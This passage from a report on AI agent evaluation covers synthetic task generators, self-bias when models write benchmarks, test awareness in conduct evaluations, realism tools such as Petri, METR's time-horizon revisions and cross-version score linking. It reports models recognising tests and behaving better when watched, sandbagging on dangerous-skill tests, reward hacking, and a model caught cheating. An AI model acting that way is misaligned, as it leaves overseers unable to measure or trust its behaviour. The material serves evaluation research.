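| New SynthAPI tasks | 0.3% → 53.0% | 1.5% → 64.0% | 20.0% → 69.8% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 14.7% → 66.4% | 26.4% → 77.0% | 61.5% → 81.5% |
| BFCL (several rounds of tool calls) | 27.3% → 51.1% | 39.3% → 53.6% | 54.4% → 65.0% |
| ASTRA-Bench (personal assistance) | 57.4% → 74.2% | 71.8% → 76.8% | 80.2% → 82.3% |

Every score rose, so the models learned skills that carry over to other environments. But the 9-billion-parameter model gained more on SynthAPI's own tasks (62.5 points) than on AppWorld (50.6), BFCL (14.3) or ASTRA-Bench (5.0). The large gain on AppWorld may be partly due to format, because Szot and colleagues based the way agents act in SynthAPI on AppWorld. ASTRA-Bench left less room to improve.

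The choice of test can change which model looks better. On the new SynthAPI tasks, the trained 9-billion-parameter model beats the untrained 27-billion-parameter model by 44 points. On BFCL the two are almost level, and on ASTRA-Bench the larger model leads by 3.4 points.

The test apps were new, but the same model had built them with the same prompts as the training apps. The two sets are therefore likely to have similar database structures, function names and irrelevant records. An agent's score on such a test depends on its general ability, its familiarity with the generator and its luck with the particular tasks. Adding more tasks from that generator reduces the effect of luck but not of familiarity. Ten tasks from each of ten unrelated generators would give better evidence of general ability than 100 tasks from one.

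*Agent-World* uses its own generator's tasks to diagnose weaknesses, but for evidence of general ability it reports results on 23 outside benchmarks.

Szot and colleagues also investigated which mixture of generated tasks teaches the most. They trained 849 models and fitted this formula to their scores:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

Here A is the number of apps, T the number of instructions per app, S the number of starting databases per instruction and D the amount of data in each database. σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the other symbols are constants fitted for each model size. The first factor sets a ceiling that rises with variety in apps and data. The second determines how close a model gets to that ceiling as the number of instructions grows.

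For example, 32,768 tasks could come from 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each, one database per instruction and D at 2. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a score of 0.75. It predicts 0.83 for the same number of tasks from 64 apps with 128 instructions each, four databases per instruction and D at 4. In practice, the second mixture raised the model's AppWorld score from 53.0% to 56.2% and its score on new SynthAPI tasks from 56% to 63%.

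The formula also predicted the results of larger training runs with an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. However, the score it predicts combines results on AppWorld and on SynthAPI's own held-out tasks, so the score partly reflects the model's familiarity with the generator. Not all generated data transfers. When Szot and colleagues trained models on Nemotron-Agentic, a large collection from NVIDIA, scores fell in five of eight comparisons.

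### When a model takes a test it wrote

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do better on tests they wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in several less widely used languages, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English. The researchers ranked the three translations of each text from first to third. They measured a model's bias as the difference between its average rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two models' tests.

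| Places gained on its own test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, separate program scores | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model writes the texts and scores the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

These are averages over four languages. When a model both wrote the texts and judged, it ranked itself first every time, so the choice of author could decide which model won. Most of Claude's advantage came from judging, while most of GPT-4.1's came from writing.

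When a model writes its own test, part of the bias seems to come from avoiding hard material. When Gemini wrote each Bemba text together with its reference translation, its translation error score was 2.7, versus 8.5 when it wrote only the texts. The same could happen when a model writes an agent task and its reference solution together. Each model also tended to repeat its own phrases, even across different topics, and texts in a model's own style may be easier for it to translate. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias, though the amount varied by model.

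These results may not carry over to agent tasks. Xu and colleagues deliberately used languages that the models handle poorly, because all three did almost perfectly in widely used ones. A verifier that compares databases also isn't affected by a model's style, although it may contain a misreading of the instruction by the model that wrote it. *Silencer* (2025) found that some models score too low on model-written benchmarks in general, so averaging over several model authors would not make a test fair to every model.

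Evidence from agent tasks is limited and mixed on whether models do better on tasks written by a related model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the tasks in *AutoGym*, is related to Claude Opus 4.6 but not to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The share of tasks that were easy was higher for Opus than for gpt-oss-120b by 26 points on the human-written suite, 29 on AutoGym's lower settings and 38 on its higher settings. The larger gaps on AutoGym could reflect an advantage for related models, but harder tasks can also widen the gap between a strong model and a weak one. On the airline tasks that Gemini models wrote for Keren and colleagues, however, Gemini-3-Flash's score fell much further than Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

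A fair experiment would have models from several families write tasks for the same environment, then test every solver on every author's tasks. Until someone has done this for agents, it is safest to have the tasks written by a model unrelated to any of those being ranked. Xu and colleagues consider a related model acceptable when the ranked models differ greatly in quality, because the bias is then too small to change their order.

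### Why recognition matters more for conduct

Developers also test an agent's conduct, such as whether it chooses to deceive a user or sabotage a project. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. In one, it told the evaluators, "I think you're testing me". Anthropic's safety reports for more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, also flag this problem.

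An agent that recognises a programming test still has to write the program. In a test of conduct, recognition can give away the answer, because the agent usually knows which behaviour the evaluator wants to see. Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share p of real situations, recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. The test will then measure a rate of

p × (1 − r)

If p is 10% and r is 80%, the measured rate is 2%. Evaluators could discard the attempts in which the agent mentions being tested, but the agent may recognise a test without saying so. If it mentions being tested in half of the tests it recognises, 60 of every 100 attempts remain, and the agent misbehaves in two of them. The measured rate rises to 3.3%, which is still only a third of the true rate.

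Recognizing a test can also make an agent behave worse. If it thinks the people in the scenario are fictional, it may misbehave because it believes nobody will get hurt. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated workplace, therefore separates remarks that the people aren't real from reasoning about what the evaluator wants.

In an ordinary skill test, an agent has the same reason to do its best whether or not it suspects it is being tested. But an agent could deliberately fail a test of a dangerous skill, or recognise a benchmark and tailor its work to the grader.

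### Measuring and improving realism

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another model's behaviour. In Petri's original version, the auditor has to invent the target's setting, including its instructions, tools and files. Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, examines a specific behaviour in depth, whereas Petri covers a broad range of behaviours.

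Petri uses a judging model to score, from 1 to 10, the target's stated awareness that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces the judge's instructions. A target gets 10 if it says that it is in a test and explains how it knows, and at least 7 if it says that it is playing a role. It gets no points for repeating something the auditor gave away. A low score can therefore mean that the target noticed nothing or that it suspected a test but didn't say so.

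Researchers can also ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute used its own staff's sessions with Claude Code as the real examples. Asking measures whether a model can tell the difference, but not whether it notices unprompted or changes its behaviour.

Researchers can also measure realism without relying on the target. The "realism win rate" is how often a judging model picks a test transcript as more realistic than a real one. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. Anthropic gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool definitions and program files for tests of reward hacking (exploiting the grading instead of doing the task). The win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, so the judge still picked the real transcript about two-thirds of the time.

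The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The targets may not have been adjusting their behaviour in the first place, or the tests may still have been artificial enough for them to recognise. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The win rate is also easily skewed, since other researchers found that the same transcript could win or lose depending on whether the judge saw it first or second.

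Petri's second version added a classifier that checks the auditor's behaviour at every turn, and Anthropic rewrote many of the starting instructions by hand. Anthropic expected these changes to reduce unspoken awareness too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, the third version can use a model's actual instructions and surrounding software through an addition called Dish. It also connects to Bloom. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make it more independent.

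More realistic wording alone does not seem to help much. When researchers gave Petri a tool that wrote more natural messages for tests of flattery, the complete conversations were no harder to distinguish from real ones, because they still had a harmful premise and developed unnaturally. This will be hard to avoid, because a test of conduct has to put the agent in a tempting situation, which is rare in ordinary work.

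*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts from a real session and has the auditor continue it. The paper compares the continuation's realism win rate with the original session's to measure how much realism the auditor has lost. A third of the real sessions used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so that the judge can't treat misbehaviour as a sign of a test.

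### What a developer would have to disclose

An outsider usually sees only a score and the name of a benchmark. To judge whether the test was independent of the agent, they would also need to know:

- when the training data ends, including later training stages, and how the developer searched it for the test tasks, their solutions and close copies. If the developer started from another company's base model, it has to report on that model's data too.
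- which task generators and suppliers the developer used for training, which model built the tasks, and whether the test came from any of them. A result from at least one unrelated generator should accompany the score.
- which models wrote, filtered and graded the test, and whether any is related to a model in the ranking.
- whether the agent had internet access, and whether anyone checked successful attempts for copied answers.
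- for tests of conduct, how often the agent mentioned being tested, how the evaluator defined and detected this, and how the results change without those attempts.

The tools need version numbers as well. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) notes that observed failures may fall because the agent improved, because someone changed the detector, or because the attack generator is out of date. Results can also depend on the auditing model, so *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports realism and awareness separately for each pair of auditor and target.

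Outsiders can sometimes check whether test questions were in a model's training data. If a base model is public, anyone can prompt it with a test question and see whether it recites the next one. For a closed model, someone has to search the training data. If the tasks are private, the developer can't do this unless the evaluator hands them over, which would end their privacy, so an independent auditor with access to both the data and the tasks would have to do the search.

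## Comparing scores after the tasks have changed

Suppose an agent scores 60% on a suite in spring. By autumn the evaluator has repaired some tasks and added harder ones, and a newer agent scores 55%. Those two scores don't show which agent is better. Evaluators create this problem every time they repair or extend a suite, but a suite they never change soon saturates. Changes to tasks are one reason Dong and colleagues could compare only a third of the agent results in developers' reports with results for the same developer's previous flagship model.

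How to compare old and new scores depends on what changed. If the suite has new tasks, the old score is still correct, but it describes a different sample of work. If the evaluator has corrected faulty tasks, the old score was partly wrong. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that 40% of the problems were faulty in the hardest tier of the original FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI rescales the old scores so that a model that solved every sound problem would get 100%, which turns a score of 30% into 50%. This is fair only if models failed all the faulty problems, but models do pass some broken tasks. If a model has a score on the corrected version, Epoch AI uses that instead.

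A new harness can change the score even if the tasks stay the same. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments, in the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% in a specialised one.

A new scoring rule can change the results of attempts that have already finished. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 attempts but cheats in 15 of those 60. Its pass rate is 60% if the evaluator counts the 15 as passes, 45% if it counts them as failures, and 53% if it discards them.

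### How METR's estimates moved

METR changed both its tasks and its software when it moved from version 1.0 of its time-horizon suite to version 1.1 in January 2026. The 73 tasks it added all came from HCAST and had passed quality checks since the first version. Of the 53 tasks it revised, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. A new human completion time changes an agent's time horizon even if the agent's attempts are the same. METR also removed 15 tasks. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were unchanged.

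METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The others were no longer available, needed major changes to the harness, or had been far behind the best models when they came out. For seven models, METR lists an estimate from each version.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
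| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Progress looked faster because the oldest models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. The doubling time measured from 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and from 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to use the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations.

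The two versions also cover different sets of models, which could explain some of the faster growth. But growth is faster under version 1.1 even between the same two models. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times under version 1.0 and 6.5 times under version 1.1.

METR switched from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both programs, and three of those models on the new tasks in both. The table gives horizons in minutes.

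| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because Vivaria's prompts suited them. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference. METR concluded that most of the change between versions came from the tasks and luck, and only a little from the software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third when only the software changed, although its scores on the tasks did not differ significantly. Changes of 10% or 20% for a single model therefore mean very little. The fall in GPT-4's horizon is harder to dismiss. The software can't explain it for the March 2023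 version, because METR ran that version on the new tasks in Vivaria.

Most of the new estimates lie inside the old confidence intervals, but this is only weakly reassuring because the intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of theirs. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It accepted a small change in what it was measuring to get a better suite.

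### Linking through shared tasks or models

An evaluator who can't rerun every old model on the new version of a benchmark can convert scores from one version's scale to the other's, using tasks that appear in both versions or models that have been run on both.

In item response theory, the chance of a pass depends on a(θ − b), where θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is discrimination. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so separate fits can put zero in different places. Suppose the shared tasks have an average difficulty of 1.0 on the old scale and 0.2 on the new one. The tasks haven't changed, so the evaluator adds 0.8 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale. An agent with an ability of 2.0 on the new scale therefore has 2.8 on the old one.

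The size of the unit can differ too, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged. To correct for this, the evaluator compares how widely the shared tasks' difficulties are spread. If their standard deviation is 1.5 on the old scale and 1.0 on the new one, the conversion is

old = 1.5 × new + 0.7

This still turns 0.2 into 1.0, but it gives the agent an ability of 3.7 instead of 2.8.

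Models tested on both versions can link the scores in the same way, and METR's results show why the unit matters. On a logarithmic scale, the average horizon of the seven models in the first table barely changed between versions, but the spread between the models grew by about a quarter, which made progress look faster. An evaluator who checked only the average might miss this and treat the versions as interchangeable.

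Linking fails if the shared tasks have become easier for reasons unrelated to ability. If newer agents have memorised them, their average difficulty on the new scale might be −0.3 instead of 0.2. The evaluator would then add 1.3 instead of 0.8 and overrate every new agent by 0.5. A repaired task can't serve as a link, even if it keeps its name. A task that every agent passes can't either, because the results don't show how easy it is.

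The shared tasks also have to test the same skill as the other tasks. Suppose the shared tasks are all programming tasks, while the new ones are negotiations. If developers then train their agents heavily on programming, linking scores through the shared tasks will make the agents look better at everything and the negotiations look harder than they are.

### One scale for dozens of benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) extends linking to many benchmarks at once. It applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, using the benchmark score in place of the chance of a pass. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is equivalent to discrimination. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, and today's models would score nearly 100% on the benchmarks of GPT-2's time, so no single benchmark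 can compare them. Models of intermediate ability link the benchmarks because they have results on several of them.

Epoch AI applies this method in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It fixes the zero and the unit of the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to 145, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling provide little information about capability.

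The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The index can still be useful for broad comparisons, but it doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do at a particular kind of work.

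The method also needs many models with results on more than one benchmark. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. The method uses only each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight.

The set of benchmarks also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Overview*, from earlier in 2026, counts 41 benchmarks instead of 59. Each new fit can change every model's score except the two whose scores Epoch AI holds fixed.

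*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of ECI scores comes from modelling assumptions, as with IQ, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of ECI. Different spacing could change that ratio. METR also considered other evidence, including interviews with Anthropic's staff.

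Random variation can look like an acceleration too. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant speed, their test wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR may have used a more reliable test.

### Keeping versions comparable

The simplest precaution is a frozen core, a set of tasks that evaluators never change and score separately in every version. METR's 102 unchanged tasks could serve as one. A core should cover a wide range of difficulty and stay private, because it can't be used to compare scores across versions once agents have memorised it or pass every task. If a core task turns out to be faulty, evaluators should remove it from every model's score, old and new, and put any repaired version outside the core.

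Rerunning older models gives the most direct comparison, but it takes time. METR says one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so running all 33 models one after another would take roughly 8 to 15 months. A few models of widely different ability are enough to link the old scores to the new ones. Evaluators have to run these models before developers withdraw them, as METR did with the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

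Reference points need exact dates and settings. Epoch AI's methodology page sets "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" at 130 on the ECI, but Anthropic released two versions of that model, in June and October 2024. Ho and colleagues' estimates for the two differ by roughly four ECI points, about a fifth of the gap between the June version and GPT-5. METR's website provides both versions of its time horizons and a dated list of changes, including its correction of March 2026.

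Evaluators should also publish results for each task, so others can remove a faulty task and recalculate the scores without running the agents again. METR publishes its data and analysis code, and ErnestScribbler used them to calculate that uncertainty in the human times makes the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. If the tasks are private, evaluators can publish the results under code names.

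Evaluators need to state the harness and settings they used. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI measured a score of 55% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with a reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but can't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report them. It publishes its own task definitions and plans to record the exact version of the code used for each run.

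### When to start a new series

These methods can also extend a series too far, because a linked scale gives a score to any model, even one that has outgrown every task used to build the scale. Ho and colleagues converted their capability scores to time horizons and projected a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive, and the models they used for the conversion had horizons of a few hours at most. Naam argues that extending METR's chart with ECI scores greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. Agreement between ECI scores and METR's horizons is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the horizons are one of the 59 inputs to ECI.

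Starting a new series of scores when the tasks change makes it clear that the measurement has changed. METR's November update added open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement than at programming. If METR averaged both kinds of task into one time horizon, adding more open-ended tasks could make progress appear to slow even if agents were improving as fast as before. Reporting a separate series for each kind of task would avoid this.

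If evaluators start a new series of scores without any overlap with the old one, nobody can tell whether progress has sped up or slowed down since the last version. Developers could also switch benchmarks whenever the old one made their new model look bad. Evaluators can avoid both problems by running several models on the old and new suites before ending the old series, then linking the two over the range of ability that both measure well. Above that range, they should report only a lower bound on the old scale, as METR did with "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, and use the new tasks to compare the strongest models.
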